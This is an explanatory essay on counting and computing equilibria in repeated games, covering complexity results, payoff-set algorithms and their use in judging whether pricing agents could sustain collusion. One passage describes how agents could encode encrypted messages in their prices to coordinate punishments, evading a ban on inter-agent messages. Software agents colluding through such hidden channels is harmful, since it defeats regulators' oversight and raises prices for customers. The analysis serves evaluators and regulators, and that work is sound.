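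A patient person could list all the equilibria of a game played once, but nobody could list those of a game repeated indefinitely, even one as small as the prisoner's dilemma.

### One-round games

Most two-player games with finitely many actions have finitely many equilibria. If a player randomises in equilibrium, all the actions it uses must earn it the same payoff, which gives equations for the other player's probabilities. Once we know which actions each player uses, these equations normally have at most one solution, so we can find every equilibrium by checking each possible combination of actions. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) gives a count of the tests this method requires. For two players with ten actions each, the count is 184,756, which a computer can easily handle.

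Game theorists call the exceptions degenerate. In a degenerate game, payoffs tie so that a player has more best replies to some strategy than the number of actions that strategy mixes. Such a game may have infinitely many equilibria, but in a one-round game a slight change to the payoffs usually breaks the ties.

A non-degenerate game always has an odd number of equilibria. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) restates a proof that uses Lemke and Howson's 1964 algorithm. The algorithm follows paths whose ends are the equilibria and one artificial point at which neither player plays anything. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and leaving out the artificial point gives an odd number of equilibria.

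A non-degenerate one-shot game has finitely many equilibria, but the list can be long. Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that no such game with n actions per player has more equilibria than the number-naming game, which has 2ⁿ − 1. Ickstadt and colleagues proved this for five actions, where the maximum is 31. It fails for six, because von Stengel had already found a game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured 63. His construction gives about 2.414ⁿ equilibria for larger n. These games need such precise payoffs that they are unlikely to arise in practice, but Ickstadt and colleagues also cite a result that the average number of equilibria grows exponentially when payoffs are random. Methods for enumerating equilibria exist, but *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) notes that counting them is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large class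 of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

### Ties that no change of payoffs can break

Repetition makes a game degenerate whatever its payoffs are, because a strategy also covers histories that never occur. In every Nash equilibrium of the two-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in both rounds, but each strategy must also specify what to do in round two if somebody cooperated in round one. Suppose the column player plans to cooperate in round two with probability p if only the row player cooperated in round one. A row player who cooperates in round one loses 1 immediately and gains 4p on average in round two, which is worth 3.6p if δ is 0.9. This is not worthwhile as long as p is at most about 0.27, so every p from 0 to 0.27 gives a different Nash equilibrium, and all of them lead to the same play.

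Subgame perfection leaves only one of these equilibria, because cooperating in the last round is never a best reply. It rules out far less when the game has no last round. At a δ of 0.9, the weighted-coin arrangement described earlier can give both players any average payoff from about 1.23 to 3. These payoffs form a continuous range, so even an infinite list would miss most of them. In practice, we could round them. The feasible and individually rational payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma fill an area of 20/3, which fewer than 70,000 squares with sides of 0.01 would cover.

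Rounding payoffs does nothing to reduce the number of strategies behind each one. Suppose both players cooperate, and answer any defection with N rounds of mutual defection before they cooperate again. A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next N rounds, so the threat deters if

δ + δ² + … + δᴺ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough when δ is below 1, but two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62. At a δ of 0.9, every punishment length N of 2 or more gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so does grim trigger. The length can also depend on when the defection happens. For example, a defection in round 1 could lead to two rounds of punishment and a defection in round 2 to three, and so on in any order. Each endless sequence of twos and threes gives a different equilibrium, and there are as many such sequences as there are points on a line. In all of these equilibria,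 both players cooperate for ever and earn 3.

Repeated games have so many equilibria because any punishment that makes a player regret deviating is harsh enough to support one. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, call this a perhaps unappreciated aspect of the folk theorem, since its proofs use the harshest punishment available.

### What a record of play leaves open

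As long as nobody deviates, all these equilibria produce the same record. A strategy for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma specifies an action after each of 349,525 histories, and playing the game once shows the player's action after only ten of them. A longer game reveals an even smaller proportion of the strategy, because the number of possible histories roughly quadruples with every round. This growth is also a problem for designers of learning algorithms. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) considers an earlier method by Zinkevich intractable because the space needed to store strategies grows exponentially with the length of the history.

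Unbroken cooperation does not even prove that the players are in equilibrium. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally would leave the same record as two that use grim trigger, but either unconditional cooperator could gain by defecting every round, since the other would never retaliate.

The unobserved part of a strategy matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a software fault makes one agent defect once. Under grim trigger, both agents average 1 from the next round onwards. If they instead punish for two rounds and then forgive, they average 2.62 when δ is 0.9. An evaluator with years of records of unbroken cooperation could not tell which outcome would follow, though she might find out by provoking a defection.

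### Counting strategies with limited recall

Real software cannot condition on an unlimited past, so we might hope for a shorter list if each player recalls only the last L rounds. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so L rounds can unfold in 4ᴸ ways. A rule without randomisation picks one of two actions for each of them. Ignoring the opening moves, when there is not yet enough history to recall, this makes 2 to the power 4ᴸ rules:

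| Rounds of recall | Possible recent histories | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

If rules may also randomise, there are infinitely many of them even with one round of recall.

Counting opening moves increases the numbers further, while removing duplicates reduces them slightly. With one round of recall and a choice of first move there are 32 rules, of which *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) drops seven because they play effectively like others. For example, a player that opens with cooperation, and cooperates after every round in which it cooperated, never uses its instructions for what to do after its own defection. Four of the 32 rules fit this description and differ only in those instructions.

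Researchers have tried to keep the numbers manageable by studying simpler rules. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) covers rules that depend only on the opponent's last three moves, not the player's own. There are 32,768 of these, opening moves included, and matching each with every other and with itself takes about 537 million games. Restricting the search to a rare type of rule also leaves too many to list. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) studies rules that cooperate with copies of themselves and never earn less than their opponent. Among rules that use three rounds of both players' moves, about seven trillion qualify, or roughly four in ten million.

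The problem is much larger when agents set prices. A seller that chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last round can face 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of its own last price and its rival's. It therefore has 15²²⁵ possible rules, or about 10²⁶⁴, and two such sellers have more than 10⁵²⁸ pairs of rules.

Yet checking any single pair is easy. Each rule is a table with 225 entries, and by the one-shot deviation principle we only need to ask whether a seller would gain by charging one of the other 14 prices once. That makes 3,150 possible departures for each seller, plus a few for the opening move. An evaluator who has both tables and knows the payoffs and δ can determine almost instantly whether the two rules form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is only the search through all the pairs that is hopeless. (Whether limited recall also restricts the payoffs that players can sustain is a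 separate question.)

### Finding just one equilibrium

An evaluator who cannot list every equilibrium might still want one to compare with observed behaviour. Playing a one-round equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, but in large games even a one-round equilibrium can be hard to find. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player one-round game, and the problem is complete for a class called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains that a particular combinatorial principle guarantees a solution to every problem in this class, and that the complete problems are the hardest in it. The principle is closely related to the argument about paths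 above. If a path has one end, it must have another, but following the path to its other end may take a very long time.

Finding an equilibrium is easier in two-player repeated games than in one-round games. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, gave a fast method for players who care about their long-run average payoff. It turns the oldest proof of the folk theorem, in which players punish for ever, into a procedure. The method first computes both players' minmax values and the actions that enforce them. It then finds a mixture of outcomes that gives both players at least these values, with the enforcing actions as the threat. The resulting strategies can be described briefly, even though the game never ends.

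In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman extended this method to games with several moves per round, such as two players crossing a grid to reach their goals. They acknowledge that the folk theorem leaves a "daunting set" of equilibria to choose from. Their algorithm looks for the payoffs that give the worse-off player the largest possible gain over its minmax value. This is a sensible choice for a designer who controls both players, but it gives an outside evaluator no reason to expect independently built agents to make the same choice.

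### Three or more players

With three players, the first step of the procedure becomes hard. When a player faces a single opponent, we can find the lowest payoff the opponent can force on the player by pretending that the opponent gains whatever the player loses. This makes the game zero-sum, so we can solve it by linear programming, a standard fast technique. With two punishers, the lowest payoff they can force depends on whether they can coordinate their random choices.

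Suppose A and B want to keep C's payoff low. Each of the three chooses left or right, and C gets 0 if all three choose the same side and 1 otherwise. If A and B toss separate coins, they both land on C's side a quarter of the time, so C gets 3/4 on average, and no other independent probabilities push C's payoff lower. If they share a coin that C can't see, they both land on C's side half the time, and C gets only 1/2. Sharing a coin also makes the best punishment easy to compute, because the problem is linear. With separate coins it isn't, since the chance of each joint action is a product of two unknown probabilities.

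Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that minmax values are hard to compute when the punishers randomise independently. They started from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether each of the n points in a network can be given one of three colours so that no two connected points match. In their game, each of two punishers names a point and a colour for it. The third player wins if the two colours break the rules of a valid colouring, or if it guesses a point that one of the punishers named. If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can use it and choose points at random, which holds the third player to an expected payoff of 1/n. If none exists, the third player can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For ten points, these values are 0.1 and about 0.103. A method that computed minmax values this precisely would therefore solve the colouring problem.

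This leaves open how hard equilibria are to find, because a threat weaker than the harshest one may be enough. Borgs and colleagues answer that question with another construction. They take any one-round game and add a player, the kibitzer, who singles out one of the original players and proposes a different action for it. If the proposed action would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Everyone else gets 0.

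Each original player can guarantee itself at least 0 by making a best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer can do so by copying some player's probabilities. Because all payments are between players, everyone must get 0 in any equilibrium of the repeated game. If the original players ever failed to play an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could propose the profitable change in that round, collect the gain, and copy for the rest of the game. So they must play an equilibrium of the original game in every round, and a fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would give a fast method for finding equilibria of two-player one-round games. The result also covers approximate equilibria, in which players can gain only a small amount by deviating.

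This game's only feasible and individually rational payoff is 0 for everyone, so it could be seen as a special case in which the folk theorem has no other payoffs to support. Borgs and colleagues reply that the argument still holds if each player can also hurt all the others slightly without lowering its own payoff. This option lowers the minmax values below 0 and adds a small region of other feasible and individually rational payoffs. In the original construction, the minmax values are trivial to compute, and the only difficulty is finding the actions that hold the kibitzer to 0.

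The proof also implies that, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution, no efficient learning procedure that works for all games can always be a best reply to itself when three or more players use it.

### How much the hardness matters in practice

Halpern, Pass and Seeman accept this proof but dispute its conclusion in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013). Borgs and colleagues require an equilibrium to withstand deviations by a player with unlimited computing power, and their players cannot store private information between rounds. If players can store such information, and everyone, including a deviating player, is limited to what a fast algorithm can compute, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players.

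The solution lets the punishers randomize together in secret. Everyone follows a fixed schedule of actions until somebody deviates. The remaining players then use their moves as a code, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Sellers, for example, could use even and odd prices. The players use this code to send each other public encryption keys, and one of them sends the others an encrypted random number. From this number they all compute the same random-looking sequence of punishments, which the deviator could predict only by breaking the encryption. Halpern and colleagues also give a version with credible threats, in which punishments end after a while and the players keep changing their keys. None of this requires a separate communication channel, so a ban on messages between agents would not prevent it.

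The order of moves also matters. Roth, Balcan and colleagues (2010), in *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games*, give a fast method for finding approximate equilibria among any number of players who take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

Hardness results also describe the worst games, and many others are easier. Andersen and Conitzer's method has the punishers randomise evenly over a few randomly chosen actions. It then calculates the most each player could earn while being punished, and looks for any outcome that gives every player at least that amount. If all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, such a punishment holds a player to slightly more than 1/2. About one outcome in four gives both players more than 1/2 in a two-player game, and about one in eight gives all three more than 1/2 in a three-player game, so the search usually ends quickly. In tests on standard families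 of two-player games, the method was faster than linear programming on random games and several others, but slower on games of price and quantity competition between firms.

In a market where three sellers each choose from 15 prices, worst-case hardness is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The one-round game has only 3,375 outcomes, so an evaluator can probably find an equilibrium of the repeated game easily, but it would be one of infinitely many.

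### What a list would have told an evaluator

An evaluator with a list of the 1,023 equilibria of the number-naming game could see that none of them gives a player less than a one-in-ten chance of winning. She could rule out any outcome not on the list. If she watched the players for long enough, she could also estimate how often they name each number and find the matching equilibrium.

The set of equilibrium payoffs in a repeated game is enough to determine the most and least that players can earn in equilibrium, without a list of the equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no equilibrium gives a player less than 1 or more than 13/3, whatever threats it uses. If two pricing agents could not jointly earn much more than the competitive profit in any equilibrium, a regulator would not need to know which equilibrium they were playing. If the set included the monopoly profit, she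 would know that collusion was possible, but not whether it was happening. Economists developed methods for computing this set because the computation does not require a list of strategies.

The set does not show how players react. Grim trigger and two-round punishment both correspond to the single point (3, 3), although one fault stops cooperation permanently under grim trigger and for only two rounds under the other. The set also leaves out effects on anyone who is not a player. Two sellers might earn the same average profit from a steady, moderately high price as from a cycle of very high prices and price wars, but the difference would matter a great deal to a customer who has to buy in a particular week.

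## How can the whole set of equilibrium payoffs be computed?

An analyst needs to test only the harshest credible punishment for each player, because if that does not deter a departure, no milder punishment will. Testing every possible threat would mean going back to listing strategies.

### One punishment for each player

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) describes a combination of strategies as a path of intended play plus a further path for every possible departure, including departures from the punishments themselves. There may be infinitely many of these paths. Abreu proved that when players discount and do not randomise, one punishment path per player is enough. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever follows a departure by player i can be replaced with the equilibrium that is worst for i. A player who departs then does no better than before,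 so the intended path is still stable, and the same replacement keeps the punishments stable. The argument requires each player to have a worst equilibrium, and Abreu showed that one exists with discounting.

Two players therefore need just three paths, one of intended play and one punishment for each player. The two punishments form a penal code. To check that the three paths are an equilibrium, we compare what a player could gain today with what the punishment would cost from tomorrow:

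(1 − δ) × (gain from the best departure) ≤ δ × (promised payoff − punishment payoff).

The promised payoff is the player's average payoff from the next round on if it complies, and the punishment payoff is its average if it does not. An outcome is sustainable if this inequality holds for every player in every round.

The following duopoly shows how much a well-chosen punishment can achieve. Two firms each choose a low, medium or high output:

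| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| High | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

In the one-round equilibrium, both firms choose medium output and earn 7. They would earn 10 each with low output, but either could then gain 5 by switching to medium. If both firms respond to a switch by returning to the one-round equilibrium forever, neither gains by switching as long as 5(1 − δ) ≤ 3δ, so δ must be at least 5/8.

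Suppose instead that after a departure the offender produces medium and its rival high for one round, and then both return to low. The offender gets −4 once and 10 from then on, an average of 14δ − 4. At δ = 0.4 this is 1.6, which is 8.4 less than the 10 it would get by continuing to produce low. The inequality then holds, since 0.6 × 5 = 3 is less than 0.4 × 8.4 = 3.36. If the offender produced low during its punishment, it would get 0 instead of −4 in that round, but the punishment would start again and its average would fall from 1.6 to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. Its rival could gain 2 by producing medium instead of high, but it would then be punished as the next offender and lose more than it gained. This penal code sustains low output at any δ of at least 5/14, or about 0.36.

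The same punishment follows every departure, large or small. Abreu writes that players who discount don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime."

### Splitting a payoff into today and tomorrow

The promise and the punishment in the inequality must both be equilibrium payoffs, but the set of equilibrium payoffs is what we are trying to find. In 1990, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti turned this circularity into a method for computing the set. Their work covers games in which players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. The simpler case is perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees every action.

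After one round of a repeated game, the players face the same game again. Any equilibrium payoff vector v therefore splits into two parts,

v = (1 − δ)g + δw,

where g is the vector of payoffs from today's actions and w is the vector of average payoffs from tomorrow on. We can treat w as a promise. It must be an equilibrium payoff vector, and it must be generous enough to make today's actions worthwhile.

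Consider the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let δ be 0.6 and the punishment be permanent defection, which is worth 1. If both players are to cooperate today, each could gain 2 by defecting. The inequality is 0.4 × 2 ≤ 0.6(w − 1), so each needs a promise of at least 1 + 0.8/0.6, or about 2.33. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Today's actions | Least promise to row player | Least promise to column player |
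|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 1 | 1.67 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

If both cooperate and each is promised exactly 2.33, they average 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2.33 = 2.6. If each is promised 3, they average 3. The promise of 3 is credible because they can keep it by cooperating again tomorrow, when each is again promised 3.

Let W be any set of candidate equilibrium payoff vectors. For each combination of actions, we find all the promises in W that satisfy the inequality for every player, using each player's lowest payoff in W as its punishment. We combine these promises with today's payoffs and add every mixture of the results that a public coin could produce. The resulting set, written B(W), contains the payoffs that players could sustain today if every promise and threat in W were credible.

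A set W is self-generating if it lies inside B(W). Each payoff in such a set is supported by promises and threats of future payoffs from the same set, and those payoffs are supported in the same way. We can therefore build strategies that deliver any payoff in the set and under which no player ever gains from a single deviation. By the one-shot deviation principle, these strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The equilibrium payoff set is the largest self-generating set.

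To find the equilibrium payoff set, we start from a set that contains it, such as all feasible payoffs, and apply B repeatedly. Enlarging W can only add promises and harsher threats, so B of a larger set contains B of a smaller one. Since B leaves the equilibrium payoff set unchanged, every set in the sequence contains it. Other payoffs disappear once the promises or threats they depend on are gone. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, restate the 1990 result that the sequence converges to exactly the equilibrium payoff set.

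### The prisoner's dilemma at different levels of patience

The feasible set includes payoffs as low as 0, so the first application of B allows punishments worth 0. But a player can always defect and get at least 1 today, so at δ = 0.6 its average payoff cannot be lower than 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and B removes all payoffs below that. The second application uses 0.4 as the punishment and raises the lower bound to 0.64, and the third raises it to 0.784. The bound's distance from 1 shrinks by 40 per cent each time, so after ten applications the bound is 0.994.

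No other payoffs are eliminated, so players with a δ of 0.6 can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff. To reach the corner at (13/3, 1), the row player defects while the column player cooperates. A public random draw then selects permanent cooperation with probability 1/3 and a repeat of that round otherwise. Any deviation leads to permanent defection. In each such round, the column player gets 0 now and an expected continuation payoff of (1/3) × 3 + (2/3) × 1 = 5/3, for a discounted average of exactly 1.

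This is consistent with the earlier finding that an average of 1.01 each requires a δ of about 0.995, because there the players tossed a weighted coin before every round. Suppose they instead make one random draw at the start, with a 1 in 200 chance that they cooperate for ever and otherwise defect for ever. The expected payoff is still 1.01, but both continuations are stable at any δ of at least 1/2. The set therefore contains averages over random draws, and a single run would give each player a payoff of 3 or 1 rather than 1.01.

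At δ = 0.4, however, cooperating today would require a promise of 1 + 1.2/0.4 = 4 to each player, and they cannot both get more than 3. If we start with the payoffs that give each player at least 1, the first application of B rules out joint cooperation and lowers the highest total payoff from 6 to 5.4. Further applications lower it to 5.16, then 5.064, and so on towards 5. The players can still take turns exploiting each other, because whoever is exploited in this round expects to be the exploiter in the next. If a fair coin decides who starts, each player's expected payoff is 2.5.

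Repeating the calculation for other values of δ gives only three possible sets, provided that the players do not randomise except with a public coin:

| δ | Corners of the equilibrium payoff set | Highest equal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | (1, 1) only | 1 |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) | 2.5 |
| 1/2 and above | (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3), (1, 13/3) | 3 |

Within each range, extra patience adds nothing. At the boundaries, a tiny change in δ makes a large difference.

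### Outer and inner polygons

In larger games, the sets quickly become too complicated to store. Abreu and Sannikov note that the nth application of B might produce as many corners as the number of action combinations raised to the power n + 1. With only four combinations, ten applications could produce about four million corners.

In 2003, Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin published a practical version. They enclose each set in a polygon whose sides face a fixed list of directions. To find how far B(W) extends in one direction, a computer solves a linear programme for each action combination and takes the largest answer. The final polygon is therefore an outer approximation, meaning that no equilibrium of the kind being studied yields a payoff outside it.

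A payoff inside the outer polygon may or may not be sustainable. To find some that definitely are, Judd and colleagues shrink the polygon by 2 or 3 per cent and test whether the smaller set is self-generating, using a version of B whose errors can only make the set too small. If the smaller set passes, every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff, and only the payoffs between the two polygons remain undecided.

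The number of directions limits the precision. Abreu and Sannikov estimate that a polygon built from L directions misses the edge of a circle of radius R by about Rπ²/(2L²). With 72 directions and a radius of 3, this error is about 0.003, and more iterations do not reduce it. An analyst who stops when successive polygons differ by less than 0.0001 may still have an error much larger than 0.0001.

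The inner approximation may also fail to start. In one of Abreu and Sannikov's examples, δ is 0.6 and the equilibrium payoff set is a narrow triangle with corners at (0, 0), (490, 440) and (440, 490). To produce the last corner, the players need to promise the first player at least 466.7, given a punishment worth 0. Shrinking the triangle by 2 per cent raises the lowest payoff to 6.2, which makes the punishment milder. The promise then has to rise to 472.9, and the smaller triangle no longer generates its own corners. Abreu and Sannikov relax the test by iterating from the small set for several rounds and checking whether the resulting sets eventually cover it. If they do, all of these sets lie within the equilibrium payoff set. In the example, this takes 31 rounds and less than a tenth of a second.

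### Keeping only the corners

Abreu and Sannikov's own method relies on the fact that a corner of the equilibrium payoff set can arise in only two ways. Either the players repeat one action combination for ever, or at least one of them is indifferent between complying and departing. To see why, suppose today's payoffs g and a different promise w produce a corner v, which then lies on the line between g and w. If both players strictly preferred to comply, they would still comply if the promise moved slightly towards v. The resulting equilibrium payoff would lie just beyond v, on the side away from w. Then v would lie between two equilibrium payoffs and could not be a corner.

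With two players, the promises that leave one of them indifferent lie on a straight line, and a line crosses the edge of a convex set at most twice. Each player has one such line, so each action combination produces at most four corners. Abreu and Sannikov reduce this to three with a further argument. The prisoner's dilemma has four action combinations and so could have 12 corners, but it has only four at δ = 0.6. Two of them, (3, 3) and (1, 1), come from repeating a single action combination. The other two come from one player exploiting the other, with the exploited player indifferent.

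Their algorithm discards all other points after each round, and they prove that it still converges to the right set. In a test on a duopoly with 15 output levels per firm and a δ of 0.8, it finished in 0.34 seconds, while a program for the 2003 method took 6 minutes 51 seconds. They call this comparison crude because the two programs were in different languages. But their method also takes fewer steps per round, unless there are many actions and the analyst accepts a rough polygon.

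Once the computer has found which constraint holds exactly at each corner, the corners are solutions of a system of equations. Abreu and Sannikov solved these equations for a duopoly with three output levels and matched the numerical answer to about twelve decimal places. The formulas also show how each corner moves when costs or demand change. When δ is 0.3 in the same game, the firms can reach the best payoffs only by switching among three output combinations, partly at random. An observer might mistake this switching for the breakdown of an agreement that both firms are still following.

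### Three players and changing conditions

With three players, the promises that leave one player indifferent lie on a plane instead of a line. A plane can intersect a solid in a polygon with any number of corners, so the limit of three per combination no longer applies.

*Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) presents a three-player game whose set of equilibrium payoffs has infinitely many corners. Only four action combinations can occur in equilibrium. One is a one-round equilibrium that gives everyone 4. In each of the others, two players get 8 and the third gets 0, though the third could get 3 by deviating. The discount factor is 1/2 and the worst equilibrium payoff is 3, so a player who accepts 0 today must be promised a future payoff of at least 6. The plane on which this player is promised exactly 6 crosses several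 edges of the payoff set, and each crossing produces a new corner. The new corners create new edges, which the plane crosses again. Each step of the computation adds 12 corners, which get closer and closer to points such as (5.62, 6.62, 3). The exact set therefore can't be written as a finite list of corners, but it is still easy to approximate, because after five steps a picture of the set looks the same as the final one.

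The same researchers also treat stochastic games, in which payoffs depend on a state, such as high or low demand, that changes over time and may respond to the players' actions. The analyst needs a separate payoff set for each state, and a promise must cover every state that could come next. In their two-state prisoner's dilemma, δ is 2/3 and the game is more likely to switch states than to stay when both players choose the same action. Joint cooperation gives each player an average payoff of about 1.73 when play starts in the poor state and 2.27 when it starts in the good one, while joint defection gives 0.73 and 1.27. Their program computed the payoff sets for both states in 0.37 seconds.

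Larger problems take longer. In another of their examples, three players decide whether to contribute to a common project, again with two states. The computation takes about three seconds, while their implementation of the 2003 method needed more than three and a half minutes. The number of states can also grow quickly. If a state records the stocks of two firms at ten levels each, there are 100 states, and so 100 sets to compute together. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* points out that finding even one equilibrium can be challenging in a stochastic game. In an ordinary repeated game, repeating a one-round equilibrium is always an equilibrium.

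If the players are extremely patient, an analyst may not need to fix δ. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for computing the set that equilibrium payoffs approach as δ tends to 1. The algorithm applies when this limit does not depend on the starting state, and it allows for noisy public signals of the players' actions. But it does not give the set for firms whose δ is 0.8.

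### When players see only a signal

Under public monitoring, players see only a signal of each other's actions, such as a market price, so promises can depend only on that signal. Deviating makes bad signals more likely, but they also occur when everyone complies.

Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation gives each player 2, joint defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. A good signal appears with probability 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/2 if one of them defects. Defecting alone gains 1 today but reduces the chance of a good signal by only 1/6. To deter defection, the payoff promised after a good signal must exceed the payoff promised after a bad one by at least 6(1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.67 when δ is 0.9 and 1.5 when δ is 0.8. If the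 players could see each other's actions, grim trigger would sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/3. Karabegovic uses the algorithm to find that, with these signals, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome when δ is 0.8 or lower.

The computation is slow because the number of corners grows exponentially. For this small game at a δ of 0.9, the first 17 rounds took about 64 hours. An optional step that simplifies the outline of the set cut this to about 10 minutes. Without this step, the algorithm produces an upper bound, meaning a set that contains every equilibrium payoff. The step drops corners, which shrinks the convex set, so it may also remove true equilibrium payoffs. Karabegovic's program handles two players with up to three actions each and runs efficiently with up to four signals.

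It also covers only strategies that depend on the public signals and involve no private randomisation. Players who randomise and condition on their own past actions may reach payoffs outside the computed set. An evaluator with access to the agents' code could check whether they do this.

### Covering the set with squares

Most of these methods assume that players randomise only with a public coin. Some games have no equilibrium of this kind when players are impatient, and the 2003 method then returns an empty set. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2010) allows players to randomise independently. Incentives are then harder to arrange because, as with Fudenberg and Maskin's randomising punishers, the promises after each action must leave the player indifferent between the actions it randomises over.

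For two players, the algorithm begins with one square large enough to hold every payoff. It deletes a square if no combination of actions and promises could produce a payoff in it. When it can delete no more squares, it splits each remaining one into four and tests again. With three players, it uses cubes and splits each into eight.

The analyst chooses an error ε in advance. If a public coin is available, the final squares cover every equilibrium payoff, including those that need private randomisation. For any payoff point in the squares, the algorithm also builds finite-state strategies that give each player at least the payoff at that point minus ε, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The squares may therefore include points that are only approximately sustainable.

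High accuracy takes a lot of computation, especially when players are patient. In the worst case, the algorithm must continue until the sides of the squares are no longer than ε(1 − δ)/2. For an error ε of 0.01, this limit is 0.002 when δ is 0.6 and 0.00005 when δ is 0.99. In tests on a game with two actions per player, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.025 raised the running time from 15 seconds to about half an hour. With three or more players, private randomisation also makes the equations non-linear and much harder to solve.

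Burkov and Chaib-draa tried their method on the duopoly with low, medium and high outputs. At a δ of 0.6, it found strategies equivalent to those Abreu based on the best penal code. The one-round punishment described earlier sustains the payoffs (10, 10) at a δ of 0.4, so their claim that these payoffs are sustainable only if δ is above 4/7 cannot be right. At 4/7, players can use a harsher punishment that holds the offender to exactly 0, its minmax value. The offender gets −4 for one round, then 3 in every later round, when it produces low and its rival produces medium.

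### What the analyst must know, and what the set leaves out

All these methods require the players' possible actions, their payoffs, their discount factors and what they observe of each other. Small errors in these inputs can change the result a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest equal payoff is 2.5 at a δ of 0.49 and 3 at 0.5. If defecting against a cooperator yields 5.5 instead of 5, joint cooperation requires a δ of at least 5/9, so it is not sustainable at 0.5. An evaluator who is unsure of the inputs should compute the set for a range of values. For AI agents, she must first decide whose payoffs and whose δ to use, since the owner's may differ from those in the training program.

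She must also choose how finely to divide the actions. With 15 prices each, two sellers have 225 price combinations, but six have more than 11 million. A coarse grid makes the problem manageable but may leave out the small price cut that would be a seller's best departure.

Even an exact computation of the set of equilibrium payoffs does not show which payoffs are likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the area of the set grows from 4.5 to 6.67 when δ passes 1/2, but the size of a region does not indicate how likely the players are to end up in it.

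The players' payoffs also don't determine how others fare. In the one-round equilibrium of the earlier quantity game, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16. If each firm produces 2 instead, the price is 8 and each still earns 16. Patient firms can sustain either outcome, and both are the same point in the set, but in the second, customers pay twice the price and get half as many goods.

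## Which features of real agents shrink the set?

The folk theorem assumes patient players who do not know when the game will end, remember everything, see every action and recognise whom they face. Software agents meet some of these conditions better than people do and others worse. Limited memory matters little, whereas noisy signals can rule out cooperation altogether in a large group.

### How many sellers can patience support?

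The threshold given earlier for n identical firms that post prices for the same product also limits how many of them can keep the monopoly price. Undercutting brings a firm the others' shares once, 1 − 1/n of the monopoly profit, and costs it its own share, 1/n, in every later period. The loss is at least as large as the gain if 1 − 1/n ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/n, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Equivalently, the monopoly price can survive with at most 1/(1 − δ) firms. At a yearly interest rate of 10 per cent, compounded continuously, this works out as follows:

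| Firms reprice | Daily chance that the relationship ends | Most firms |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | None | 10 |
| Once a day | None | 3,650 |
| Once a day | 1% | 97 |
| Once an hour | 1% | 2,325 |

Faster repricing helps firms keep prices high because an undercutter has less time to profit before the others respond. It does not help if the risk that the interaction ends applies to each price change instead of each day. If that risk is 1 per cent per price change, at most 100 firms can sustain the high price, however often they reprice.

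Firms need more patience here as their number grows, because each firm's share shrinks while the gain from undercutting rises. In other games, the gain from deviating and the loss from punishment stay the same as the group grows. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that the required δ then does not depend on the number of players, if everyone sees everything.

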